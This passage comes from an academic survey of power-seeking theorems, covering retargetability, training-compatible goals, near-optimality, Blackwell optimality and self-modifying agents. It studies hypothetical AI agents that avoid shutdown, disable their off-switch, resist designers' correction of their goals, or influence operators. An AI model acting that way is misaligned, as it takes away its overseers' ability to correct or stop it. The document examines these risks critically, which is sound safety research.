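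According to Turner and Tadepalli, these agents are all retargetable from death to survival. If some setting of an agent's inputs makes death the more likely choice, we can permute the inputs to make survival more likely. In the first row, for example, the maximiser chooses the ghost. If we swap the values of the ghost and the cherry, we get the third row, where it chooses the cherry. If we swap the ghost and the apple instead, we get the last row, where it chooses the apple. The same two swaps turn the second row into the fifth and fourth rows, respectively. Each row that favours death therefore has two counterparts that favour survival, and no two counterparts are the same.

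The general theorem follows the same pattern. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and suppose we have n permutations that meet three conditions. Each permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. The new settings are all allowed. Different permutations never produce the same new setting, even from different starting points. Every setting that favours A then has n counterparts that favour B, and it shares them with no other setting. So in each orbit, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. With one way to die and 500 ways to survive, among the settings that favour one or the other, at least 500 out of every 501 favour survival. Turner and colleagues conjectured a result of this strength in 2021 but proved only that at least as many settings favour the larger set as the smaller one.

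If B contains n copies of A, the theorem covers any agent whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of its options, including agents that make random errors and agents that consider a few options and take the best. The inputs needn't be utilities. For example, an agent might read a number from 1 to 6 and walk into the ghost only if the number is 1. Exchanging 1 with each of the other numbers shows that the agent survives in five of the six settings. But an agent that always walks into the ghost isn't retargetable, because no change to its inputs changes what it does.

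A reader of Turner and Tadepalli pointed out that comparing options by which is more likely in "most settings" can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Suppose an agent chooses among A, B and C, and its inputs have three settings. It chooses A with probability 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 in the three settings, B with probability 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, and C with probability 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A is then more likely than B in two of the three settings, B is more likely than C in two, and C is more likely than A in two. The reader proposed comparing average probabilities instead, which are all 1/3 in this example. Turner welcomed the suggestion, and the reader thought that the main results about power would probably survive the change.

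### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli also apply the theorem to agents that have to learn. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple, avoids traps and collects items such as keys and swords. The game is hard for learning systems because rewards are rare. Turner and Tadepalli reasoned about what different algorithms could learn, without running an experiment.

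At the start, the player can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose the player will die unless it moves down. If we attach rewards to the five moves and permute them, four fifths of the arrangements favour some other move, so the agent tends to die. If we attach rewards to the screens the player might see much later, most arrangements favour a screen only a living player can reach, so the agent tends to move down. The theorem therefore gives opposite predictions for goals about moves and goals about results. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents with goals about moves less worrying, but also less useful.

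Turner and Tadepalli then ask whether the player will leave the first room. Many more screens are possible outside the room than inside it, so an agent that can reach any screen, and picks the one with the highest reward, will usually leave. Real algorithms vary in how well they explore. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, whatever rewards we attach to the items. It can't be retargeted to the other rooms, so the theorem doesn't apply. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms and find a sword there can be retargeted. If it stays in the first room and takes the key, the key must have a higher reward than the sword, so exchanging the two rewards would make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, which explores much better than DQN, to be more retargetable still.

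They speculate that this is true in general, because people value a learning algorithm for its ability to learn any task they give it. In 2022 they thought the only reason trained agents did not resist being switched off was that the agents could not yet learn the complicated actions required.

We can calculate how the tendency appears as an agent learns. Suppose the agent has a million buttons. One leads to a garden, one to a workshop, and the rest switch the agent off. The agent practises by pressing buttons at random, starting afresh each time, and then chooses the best outcome it has found. Its goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in one of the six possible ways.

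With fewer than about 347,000 practice presses, the agent will probably end up switched off whatever its goal is, because it probably hasn't found either alternative. Between 347,000 and 693,000 presses, it will probably stay on if being off is the worst outcome, which is true for two of the six goals. After 693,000 presses, it has probably found the alternative it prefers, so it will probably also stay on if being off is the second-best outcome. This brings the total to four of the six goals, the same as for the maximiser in Pac-Man.

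A perfect agent would favour staying on for those four goals from the start, but the learner does so only after a lot of practice. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under mild conditions, if a sequence of decision rules approaches a rule that has the tendency, the rules in the sequence will also have it from some point onwards. In our example, the learner reaches that point at 693,000 presses, but with a billion buttons it would reach it at 693 million. If the conjecture is true, capable enough agents have the tendency, but we still wouldn't know how capable they need to be.

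### Agents that choose at random

The random chooser is an awkward case for the theory. It has no reason to avoid the ghost, yet it survives two times out of three because two of the three endings involve survival. It also trivially satisfies the definition of retargetability, because no setting makes death more likely than survival and so there is nothing to redirect.

The other columns of the Pac-Man table also average two thirds, because those agents respond only to the values of the endings, and each ending has each value equally often. Every ending therefore has the same average chance of being chosen across all the arrangements, however well or badly the agent chooses. If there were one way of being switched off and 99 ways of staying on, the average chance of staying on would be 99 per cent for both a brilliant planner and an agent that chooses at random.

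Among agents that can bring about the same outcomes, then, choosing better makes the choice depend more on the agent's goal without strengthening the average tendency to survive. The maximiser always survives under four utility functions and never under the other two, while the random chooser has the same chance of surviving under all six. Bostrom explained instrumental convergence by saying that intelligent agents recognise their reasons to survive. The theorem supports a similar prediction but not that explanation, because it also covers agents that recognise no reasons.

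Turner and Tadepalli distinguish choosing an outcome at random, like driving to a random destination, from acting at random, like turning the steering wheel at random. Suppose Pac-Man must make ten correct turns to reach either of two fruits, with four directions to choose from each time. If he picks a fruit at random and knows the way, he reaches it. If he picks each turn at random, his chance of reaching a particular fruit by its one correct route is about one in a million. The random chooser in the table picks an outcome at random and then always reaches it.

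More capable agents can bring about more outcomes, and if most of the additional outcomes require staying on, the tendency to stay on grows. This is a good answer to the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with capability. But the simplest versions of the result still idealise, because they assume perfect execution even though they don't assume perfect choice. To apply them to a real agent, we have to list only the outcomes it knows how to bring about, and then check that most of these still require staying on.

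### Goals that training leaves open

The theorem requires that we allow every permuted setting. This condition holds automatically if we allow all utility functions, but training doesn't produce all of them. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore allow only goals consistent with an agent's training.

The agent is assumed to learn a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one the developers used. A goal is training-compatible if the agent's behaviour in training was optimal for it. In the game CoinRun, for example, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both training-compatible goals. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

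Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that a trained agent enters a situation unlike any it met in training, and can either shut down or carry on. We cannot infer from the agent's behaviour in training what rewards its goal gives to states it never visited, so we can swap those rewards and still have a training-compatible goal. They swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for another new state that the agent can visit repeatedly.

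In the model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent can enter the other state immediately and remain there, so that a reward of 1 per step has a total discounted value of 10. If the reward is 30 for shutdown and 2 per step for the other state, shutdown is worth 30 and the other state is worth 20. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 2 and the other state worth 300. The same swap turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on.

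If n such states are available, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine states, that is at least 90 per cent. A state counts if the agent's visits to it, discounted for delay, add up to more than 1. If the agent can stay in the state once it arrives, the state can be up to 22 steps away when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and up to 459 steps away when γ is 0.99. So more patient agents tend to have more states that count.

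Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and hope that others will relax them. The assumption of finitely many states and actions is probably the least serious, since Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem holds without it. The assumption that rewards are never negative matters much more. Suppose the rewards −1, −2 and −3 are assigned in some order to shutdown and to two states where the agent could remain. With γ at 0.9, carrying on gives a discounted return of at most −10, while shutdown gives at least −3, so the agent prefers shutdown under all six assignments.

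The result also requires that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training, because training constrains the rewards for those states. The shutdown state must be new as well, so the result doesn't cover an agent that practised accepting shutdown in training unless the new kind of shutdown counts as a different state.

The assumption that the agent learns a goal leaves out agents that only follow rules, which Ngo thought training might produce. But the most doubtful assumption is that training is equally likely to select any compatible goal. By Krakovna and Kramar's definition, the compatible goals in CoinRun include spinning on the spot whenever the coin is out of place, and countless others just as strange. If training had picked a compatible goal at random, the agent would probably have done something bizarre when the coin moved, but it did something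 simple that had worked before.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on whether agents treat human override as a disadvantage, criticises Krakovna and Kramar for moving the idealisation from optimality to training-compatibility "rather than discharging it". This criticism may understate the problem, because Krakovna and Kramar's proof still assumes that the agent chooses the best action for its learned goal. Turner and Tadepalli's results suggest that one could weaken this assumption, but someone would have to show that the exchange of rewards still works for agents that choose less well.

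### How goals are distributed

Permuting the values of outcomes is a natural way to represent ignorance. Tarsney argues that if we know nothing about an agent's final goals, we should treat every permutation of its utility function as equally likely. But we usually know something about the people who built the agent and what they wanted it to do. Thorstad objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the theorems are neutral about designers, so they show only what might happen if designers used no judgement, and at most that designers should use some.

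Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that agents may have less reason to resist shutdown in the cases that matter most. If an agent would cause a catastrophe by continuing to operate, the catastrophe would also frustrate many of the goals the agent might have.

Turner and Tadepalli can reply that useful systems have to be retargetable, because their owners want to give them different tasks. They also speculate that a different training reward would give an agent different internal goals, much as changing someone's reward circuitry would change their priorities. But an agent can be easy to redirect without being equally likely to have every goal. A taxi can go to any address in a city, but counting the addresses on each side of the river doesn't show where passengers will ask to go.

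Turner was once confident that the theorems had practical implications. In a doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) inferred from them that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. Turner also estimated about a 70 per cent chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years, though not from the theorems alone. Turner still found the theory beautiful, but later had doubts about the theorems because reward adjusts a network during training and the network need not end up pursuing that reward. Both the 2021 paper and the paper with Tadepalli tend to treat reward as the agent's goal, though Turner thought the paper with Tadepalli did so less.

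Turner went further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, rejecting the inference from "most goals that fit the training have this property" to "training will probably produce this property". One of its examples is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems out of 100 million. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets most of the other problems wrong, so the same inference would wrongly predict that the network can't learn to add. Turner had written two papers of counting arguments, and described them as "irrelevant".

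In the discussion that followed, some researchers replied that this was the wrong target, because Evan Hubinger and others who use counting arguments don't mean to count functions. Hubinger says that these arguments count settings of a network's parameters, and one function may correspond to many more settings than another. Turner doubts that anyone understands those settings well enough to count them.

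Another critic defended reasoning from ideal cases, arguing that if an AI system would be dangerous even with perfect training, flaws in the training are unlikely to make it safe. Similarly, if our equations predict that a rocket will miss the moon, errors that the equations leave out are unlikely to make it hit. This is persuasive if the flaws are random and safety is a small target. But the ways in which networks generalise aren't random, and in the addition example they are why the network gets the right answers.

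Turner mainly criticised the idea that systems which learn to predict text, and then receive a little further training, will start scheming on their own. When asked about systems that undergo very long reinforcement learning until they pursue outcomes in many different situations, Turner replied, "You train for agency, you might well get agency." Even then, Turner did not think disaster would follow by default.

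The odds that an agent stays on depend heavily on the distribution of goals. Suppose there is one way of being off and 99 ways of staying on. If every permutation is equally likely, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of staying on. If training makes each goal that favours shutdown 99 times as likely as each of the others, the odds are even. If it makes them 10,000 times as likely, the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of shutdown. If training instead rewards persistence and makes those goals a tenth as likely as the others, the odds of staying on rise to 990 to 1. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem justifies the 99 to 1 ratio for many imperfect agents as well as perfect ones, but we have to study training to know how much it changes the odds.

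## Whether nearly optimal results mean nearly optimal behaviour

Even if we knew how goals were distributed, an argument that starts from perfect agents would still need to show that agents with nearly optimal results behave like optimal ones. People usually call an agent nearly perfect when it earns nearly as much reward as possible, because reward is easy to measure. But a claim about shutdown concerns which action the agent takes, and two agents can earn almost the same reward while taking opposite actions.

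### Smooth values and sudden choices

In 1959, Claude Berge proved a theorem about how the solution to an optimisation problem changes as the problem changes. Suppose an agent has a fixed, finite list of actions, and the value of each action changes continuously as we vary something such as the agent's patience. Then the highest value the agent can achieve also changes continuously, but the best action can change suddenly.

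This happens in our toy case at γ = 5/6. Doing nothing is worth 0, while disabling the switch is worth −0.012 at γ = 0.833 and 0.024 at γ = 0.834. As γ rises from one to the other, the most the agent can achieve increases only from 0 to 0.024, but the best action changes from accepting shutdown to preventing it.

Berge's theorem implies that if an action is best at every stage as we approach a limit, it is still among the best at the limit. For example, disabling the switch is best as γ falls towards 5/6 and joint best at exactly 5/6. But doing nothing is also best at 5/6, although it isn't best at any higher γ. So the agent at the limit may be free to do things that none of the agents leading up to it would do.

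These jumps matter only when options are nearly tied. If one action beats all the others by more than ε, every ε-optimal agent will take it. We therefore need to know how often shutdown comes within ε of the best alternative.

### How often shutdown is good enough

Suppose an agent can go straight to any of n + 1 end states and stay there. It is switched off in one of them and stays on in the other n. As before, we draw the reward for each state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so shutdown is best for 1 goal in n + 1. We measure ε in reward per step.

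An ε-optimal agent may accept shutdown if the reward for being off is within ε of the highest reward. If the reward for being off is x, this requires that none of the other n rewards exceeds x + ε. The probability of that is (x + ε)^n, or 1 if x + ε is more than 1. Averaging over all values of x gives the share of goals for which the agent may accept shutdown:

1/(n + 1) + ε − ε^(n+1)/(n + 1)

| ε | 2 alternatives | 99 alternatives | 9,999 alternatives |
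|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 33.4% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 0.01 | 34.3% | 2% | 1.01% |
| 0.1 | 43.3% | 11% | 10.01% |

As ε shrinks, the share of goals for which an ε-optimal agent may accept shutdown smoothly approaches the perfect agent's share, so this is a regular limit. The two shares differ by at most ε, however many alternatives there are, but their ratio can be very large. With 9,999 alternatives and ε = 0.1, the ε-optimal agent may accept shutdown for about 1,000 times as many goals as a perfect agent would. As the number of alternatives grows, the perfect agent's share tends to zero, but the ε-optimal agent's share tends to ε.

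The agent must accept shutdown only if being off beats every alternative by more than ε. With n alternatives, this is true for a share (1 − ε)^(n+1)/(n + 1) of goals. With two alternatives and ε = 0.1, the agent must accept shutdown for 24 per cent of goals, must stay on for 57 per cent, and can do either for the other 19 per cent. With 99 alternatives and the same ε, it must accept shutdown for fewer than one goal in a million, must stay on for 89 per cent, and can do either for 11 per cent.

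When the agent has this freedom, its behaviour depends on something other than how much reward it earns. If it stays on whenever that is good enough, it will accept shutdown even less often than a perfect agent. If it defers to its operators whenever that is good enough, it will accept shutdown for 11 per cent of goals, losing at most 0.1 reward per step. If it picks at random among the end states that are good enough, it will end up off 1 per cent of the time on average, the same as the perfect agent, because nothing distinguishes being off from the other end states.

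In an appendix to the doctoral thesis, Turner proved more general results for finite environments. As ε goes to zero, the probability that some ε-optimal policy takes a given action approaches the probability that some optimal policy takes it. If one action is more than k times as likely as another to be optimal, it is also more than k times as likely to be ε-optimal when ε is small enough. The POWER of an agent that follows ε-optimal policies is at most ε below that of a perfect agent. But if ε is as large as 1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy is ε-optimal.

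Turner did not think these results were very interesting in practice, because ε might have to be extremely small. In the example with 9,999 alternatives, staying on is 9,999 times as likely to be optimal as shutdown, but for it to be even 5,000 times as likely to be ε-optimal, ε has to be below about 0.0001. Turner also warned that an agent could seek power less often than the theorems suggest if it had some rule for choosing among good enough policies. The theorems show only that a suitable policy exists, and the agent might follow another.

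### Noisy choices

An ε-optimal agent never makes a large mistake, but a real agent might choose well most of the time and occasionally choose very badly. Suppose such an agent compares two options, shutting down and staying on. If it stays on, it goes to the best of the n alternatives. It estimates how much better staying on would be, with a random error distributed uniformly between −w and w. We can calculate how often it stays on, averaged over all goals.

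| Largest possible error, w | 2 alternatives | 99 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 58.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 63.5% | 87.0% |
| 0.1 | 66.5% | 97.0% |
| 0 | 66.7% | 99.0% |

When the errors are very large, the agent is about as likely to stay on as not. As the errors shrink, its chance of staying on rises smoothly from 1/2 to n/(n + 1), as we would expect from Bostrom's argument.

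Now suppose the agent estimates the value of each end state separately, makes errors of the same size for all of them, and goes to whichever looks best. Its average chance of staying on is then n/(n + 1) at every level of noise, for the same reason as with Turner and Tadepalli's Pac-Man. With 99 alternatives and very large errors, this agent stays on 99 per cent of the time, while the agent that compares only two options stays on about half the time.

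So we need to know which options the agent compares before we can say whether better judgement strengthens its tendency to stay on. If operators ask an agent whether they may switch it off, it probably faces something like the choice between two options. If it is planning a long task that could end in many ways, one of which is shutdown, its choice may be more like the choice among a hundred.

Turner and Tadepalli also analyse an agent that has to learn the rewards for the five opening moves in Montezuma's Revenge. It usually makes the best move it has found so far, sometimes tries one at random, and after a fixed number of trials settles on the move that looks best. The probability that it has tried every move approaches 1 exponentially fast. If it always tried moves at random, this probability would be 94 per cent after 20 trials and 99.99 per cent after 50. Once it has tried them all,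 it chooses as well as a perfect agent. But Turner and Tadepalli show that most goals lead it away from any particular move even before then, because its ignorance affects all five moves alike.

### Patience and wasted time

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, losing a total of 1 is serious for an agent with γ = 0.9, whose total can't exceed 10, but trivial for a more patient agent with γ = 0.99999, whose total can reach 100,000. To make such shortfalls comparable, we can multiply every total by 1 − γ, so that the totals also lie between 0 and 1.

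Suppose the agent can wait where it is without harming its prospects. If it waits k steps before starting on the best plan, the plan's value is multiplied by γ^k, so the delay reduces the value by at most 1 − γ^k. An agent with ε = 0.01 can therefore wait k steps whenever 1 − γ^k ≤ 0.01.

| Discount factor γ | Idle steps it can afford |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 100 |
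| 0.99999 | 1,005 |

For any fixed γ, a small enough ε prevents the agent from wasting even one step. But if ε is fixed, the number of steps the agent can waste grows without bound as γ approaches 1. The limit of small ε is therefore not uniform in γ, since no single ε ensures that the agent acts promptly at every degree of patience.

Irreversible losses, by contrast, don't shrink as the agent becomes more patient. In our toy case, the scaled value of disabling the switch instead of doing nothing is γ − 5(1 − γ), which is 0.4 at γ = 0.9, 0.94 at γ = 0.99, and 0.994 at γ = 0.999. Greater patience makes the one-off penalty less important, while the loss from permanent shutdown approaches all the available reward. So a patient agent can be nearly optimal while being careless about anything it can fix later, but it can't be careless about shutdown if it has much to gain by staying on.

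This makes the argument about shutdown stronger than some other arguments about instrumental convergence. A perfect agent might start gathering resources immediately, but a patient agent that is nearly optimal may leave them alone for a long time if they will still be there in a thousand steps. We can predict that it will act soon only if somebody else might take them first.

Turner and colleagues prove a similar result about POWER. If an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.999, that is at most 0.001. But the gap between permanent shutdown and a permanent choice between two states (1/2 against 2/3 with uniform rewards) stays the same however patient the agent is. For a very patient agent, large differences in POWER therefore come from changes that it can't quickly reverse.

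### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

In their main theorem, Turner and colleagues use agents that maximise average reward to stand in for agents with γ = 1. But an agent that maximises average reward can behave differently from every agent with γ below 1.

Suppose two equally long routes lead to a workshop, where the agent will stay forever and earn 1/2 at every step. On one route, the agent also picks up a coin worth 1, which makes that route better for every discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1. But one coin doesn't change the average over an endless future, so an agent that maximises average reward can take either route.

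In Norton's terms, the limit property and the limit system disagree, as they did for the ellipsoid. The share of agents that take the coin is 100 per cent throughout the sequence, so its limit as γ approaches 1 is also 100 per cent. But the agent that supposedly lies at the end of the sequence has no reason to take the coin. This is consistent with Berge's theorem, because the route with the coin is still among the best at the limit, where the other route is equally good.

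Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that average reward can also change abruptly when the agent's policy hardly changes. Suppose an agent is in an empty room, where it earns nothing, and at each step has a probability p of walking into a garden, where it will earn 1 per step for ever. If p is zero, its average reward is 0. If p is one in a million, its average reward is 1, because it will eventually reach the garden and a finite wait doesn't affect the long-run average. At γ = 0.99, by contrast, its scaled total rises smoothly from 0 when p is zero to 0.0001 when p is one in a million, 0.50 when p is one in a hundred, and 0.99 when p is 1.

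In 1962, the mathematician David Blackwell introduced a stricter standard that avoids these problems. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every γ from some point below 1 up to, but not including, 1. Of the two routes, only the one with the coin is Blackwell-optimal. Every Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises average reward, but a policy can maximise average reward without being Blackwell-optimal, as taking the route without the coin does.

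Blackwell proved that every finite environment has such a policy, and Grand-Clément and Petrik set out the main steps of a proof. The value of a fixed policy, as a function of γ, is one polynomial divided by another. The difference between two policies' values has the same form, so unless the policies are always equally good, they can be equally good at only finitely many values of γ. There are finitely many pairs of policies and finitely many starting states, so beyond some value of γ below 1, no two policies switch order. A policy that is best just above that value therefore stays best as γ rises towards 1.

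*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that we can therefore divide the range of γ into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. The final segment contains the limiting behaviour, so the Blackwell-optimal policy correctly describes what perfect agents do as they become more and more patient. The average-reward criterion may leave this question open.

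The segments before the last one can be misleading. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the best policy can switch back and forth between two options as many times as we like as γ increases. We can adapt one of their examples to shutdown. Suppose an agent earns 1 if it lets its operators switch it off now. If it refuses, it earns nothing now, 6 at the next step and −8 at the step after that, and then the operators switch it off anyway. Refusing is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is 0.88 at γ = 0.2, 1.12 at γ = 0.4, and 0.72 at γ = 0.6. The agent refuses only if γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. So if we saw agents resist shutdown at γ = 0.4 but not at γ = 0.2, we would be wrong to conclude that still more patient agents would resist too.

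### How much patience is enough

To use this limit for real agents, we need to know where the last segment begins. Grand-Clément and Petrik give the first bound that holds for every finite environment whose rewards and probabilities are fractions. It depends on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the denominator of the fractions. Our toy case has three states (deciding, on and off), whole-number rewards no larger than 5, and no chance events. For any such environment, the bound guarantees that perfect agents have reached their final behaviour once γ is within about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ of 1, but in our case the last change happens at γ = 5/6.

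The bound is this loose because it has to cover the worst environment of that description, and Grand-Clément and Petrik expect that others can tighten it. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) includes results about games between two players with opposed interests. If we fix one player's policy, the other faces an ordinary problem with its own threshold. Patience that exceeds the thresholds of all these problems is also enough for the game. This might help us model a contest between an agent and the people trying to switch it off.

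More patience isn't always better for an agent that calculates with limited precision. Suppose it rounds every total to six significant figures. At γ = 0.999, the workshop is worth about 500 and the coin adds about 1, so the agent can tell the two routes apart. At γ = 0.9999999, the workshop is worth about 5,000,000, so the extra 1 is lost in rounding, and the agent is as indifferent to the coin as one that maximises average reward. For this sort of reason, *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) recommends a γ that is high enough to reach the last segment but not too close to 1. A perfect agent with unlimited precision would never have this problem, so here again the answer depends on which limit we take first.

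Researchers who train AI systems to reason have a practical use for Blackwell optimality. Suppose a system can solve a problem in three ways. A careful method succeeds 90 per cent of the time and takes 100 steps, a rambling method succeeds equally often but takes 1,000 steps, and a hasty method succeeds 80 per cent of the time and takes 10 steps. Without discounting, the careful and rambling methods tie for best. With γ = 0.99, the hasty method is best. With any γ between about 0.9987 and 1, the careful method is best, so it is the Blackwell-optimal one. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts the standard because it picks out the shortest policy among those that succeed most often.

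### From infinite patience back to finite patience

Turner and colleagues proved that POWER is continuous at γ = 1 but left the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work. Turner answered much of it in the thesis. For almost all reward functions, Blackwell-optimal policies and policies that maximise average reward lead to the same long-run patterns. They can differ only if two patterns tie exactly for the highest average reward, which has probability zero if we draw rewards at random from a continuous range.

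A result that holds for "almost all" reward functions may not hold for the ones people choose, because people don't draw rewards at random. Developers often give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else, which makes ties very common. In Turner's example, exactly one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. The agent can go up or down, and more states lie above than below. For most positions of the reward, every sufficiently patient agent strictly prefers to go up, yet for most positions going down also achieves the highest possible average reward. Counting the policies that maximise average reward therefore wouldn't show which way patient agents go.

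Even when there are no ties, no γ below 1 is high enough for every goal, but we may only need it to be high enough for most goals. Suppose that the agent can shut down immediately, or can travel for k extra steps, earning nothing on the way, to any of n other end states. With independent and uniform rewards, shutdown is best if its reward is higher than γ^k times the highest of the others. Averaging over the rewards, we find that staying on is best for a share of goals equal to

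γ^k × n/(n + 1)

With 99 alternatives, each 10 extra steps away, staying on is best for 35 per cent of goals at γ = 0.9, 90 per cent at γ = 0.99, and 98 per cent at γ = 0.999. The share approaches the average-reward figure of 99 per cent, and the formula gives the gap at each γ. But if the alternatives are 1,000 extra steps away, staying on is best for only 36 per cent of goals even at γ = 0.999. An agent can therefore choose perfectly, have 99 alternatives to shutdown, and still accept shutdown for most goals, because the alternatives are too far away given its patience.

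## Whether small errors stay small

The nearly optimal agents considered so far mostly face a single choice, so we can work out the total loss from an error. But errors can build up. An agent's early choices may change how it makes later ones, and an agent that deals with other agents has to respond to their errors as well as its own. We begin with goal preservation, one of the behaviours on Bostrom's list, because an agent that changes its goal changes every choice it makes afterwards.

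### A perfect agent that can rewrite itself

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study an agent that at every step takes an action in the world and chooses the policy it will follow at the next step, which may be its current one. That policy then determines the next action and the next choice of policy. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, discounted by γ, so no future is worth more than 1/(1 − γ).

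Suppose such an agent is playing chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its own utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future. If it judges each future by the utility function it will have by then, it makes the change, because every position will then count as perfect. If it judges by its present function but fails to foresee that the change will affect its later moves, it is indifferent and may make the change by accident. If it judges by its present function and does foresee the effect, it keeps that function, because its future self would otherwise have no reason to win at chess.

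Everitt and colleagues call agents of this last kind realistic. They prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts by modifying itself chooses as well as the original would have, judged by the original utility function. This is because installing a policy that would choose badly after some possible observation has a lower expected value than keeping the current one, so an optimal agent wouldn't install it. Hibbard had already shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent won't modify its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues also cover agents that break ties arbitrarily.

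"Harmless" here means harmless to the original goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. So the theorem supports this part of the instrumental convergence thesis, at least for perfect agents that evaluate the future in the right way. Everitt and colleagues suggest that we can regard perfect rationality as a limit point for increasing intelligence. If so, we might expect an almost perfect agent to lose almost nothing by being able to rewrite itself.

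### An almost perfect agent that can rewrite itself

Tětek and colleagues use the same model to show that this expectation can fail. Suppose an agent is ε-optimal when it starts, and by step t it has turned into an agent that will lose an amount δ from then on. Seen from the start, discounting shrinks that loss to γ^(t−1) × δ. Being ε-optimal at the start only requires this discounted loss to be at most ε, so the loss at step t can be as large as

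min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The second term is a ceiling, since the agent can't lose more than everything.

With γ = 0.99, the most an agent can earn is 100. If ε = 0.01, it initially loses at most one ten-thousandth of that. The bound on its loss grows to 0.03 at step 101 and 1.5 at step 501, and reaches its ceiling of 100 after about 917 steps.

Tětek and colleagues describe an agent that comes close to this worst case. It has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and each of its policies replaces itself with a slightly different one. With our numbers, its policies take the good action for the first 917 steps and the worthless action from then on. At the start, everything the agent could earn after step 917 is worth just under 0.01, so the agent is ε-optimal even though it will earn none of it.

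Making the agent more accurate may delay the collapse. The table shows roughly how many steps the bound takes to reach its maximum.

| Discount factor γ | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.000001 | ε = 0.0000000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 67 | 154 | 241 |
| 0.99 | 917 | 1,834 | 2,750 |
| 0.999 | 11,508 | 20,714 | 29,920 |

At γ = 0.99, making the agent ten thousand times more accurate only doubles how long the guarantee lasts, from 917 steps to 1,834. Another ten-thousandfold improvement adds about 916 more steps. The required accuracy therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps the guarantee must cover.

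The answer therefore depends on the order of limits. At any fixed step, the possible loss vanishes as ε goes to zero, which agrees with the theorem about perfect agents. The bound exists for every finite case but isn't uniform in time, because with ε fixed at any positive value, the possible loss rises over time to everything the agent could have earned.

This need not worry someone who discounts the future at the agent's rate, because the total loss measured from the start never exceeds ε. It matters if designers chose the discount factor only for convenience. They might set γ = 0.99 because planning further ahead takes too much computation, yet care as much about what the agent does at step 10,000 as at step 1.

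The timing of the assessment also matters. An agent that is ε-optimal in every situation it reaches, including after each change to itself, can never lose more than ε from any of those situations onward. The collapse is possible because the agent has to be ε-optimal only at the start, and its successors don't have to be. So a developer who finds a system nearly optimal before release has learned little about what it may later become, but one who can repeat the test on each new version is in a much better position.

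Even at early steps, the guarantee covers only an average over what the agent might observe. If an event at the first step has a probability of 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, an agent that earned nothing after that event would lose 99, but its expected loss would be only 0.0099. An agent with ε = 0.01 can therefore fail completely and immediately in one case out of ten thousand.

### How much the worst case assumes

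Tětek and colleagues emphasise that their theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that every such agent will do this badly. They also assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, that its utility function neither rewards nor punishes such changes, and that nobody outside can correct it. They think an agent with more limited means might still manage almost any change given enough time, for example by influencing its operators.

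Suppose, as a simple model of chance errors, that an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance at every step of adopting a useless goal, and that it never recovers. With γ = 0.99, this lowers its expected value at the start by about 1 out of a possible 100. The probability that it still has its original goal is 91 per cent after 917 steps, 37 per cent after 10,000, and 0.005 per cent after 100,000. This decline is much slower than in the worst case, but the agent still eventually loses its original goal.

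Now suppose that the operators notice and repair each fault, taking ten steps on average. The agent then has the wrong goal only about 0.1 per cent of the time, however long it runs. Outside correction therefore makes a bigger difference than a modest gain in accuracy. But this calculation assumes that the faulty agent lets the operators repair it. If the agent still plans well and its new goal is merely different rather than useless, Everitt and colleagues' theorem gives us a reason to expect it to resist repair.

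An agent that knew it was fallible might be more reluctant to change itself. Tětek and colleagues leave this open. They note that the agent's reasoning about its own fallibility could contain errors of the same size, so knowing it was fallible wouldn't necessarily help.

### Errors of knowledge

In this model, an agent with a slightly wrong goal doesn't drift further and further from the right one, provided that it optimises perfectly. Tětek and colleagues prove that if the agent's utility function is off by at most ε at every step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), whether or not it can modify itself and however long it has been running.

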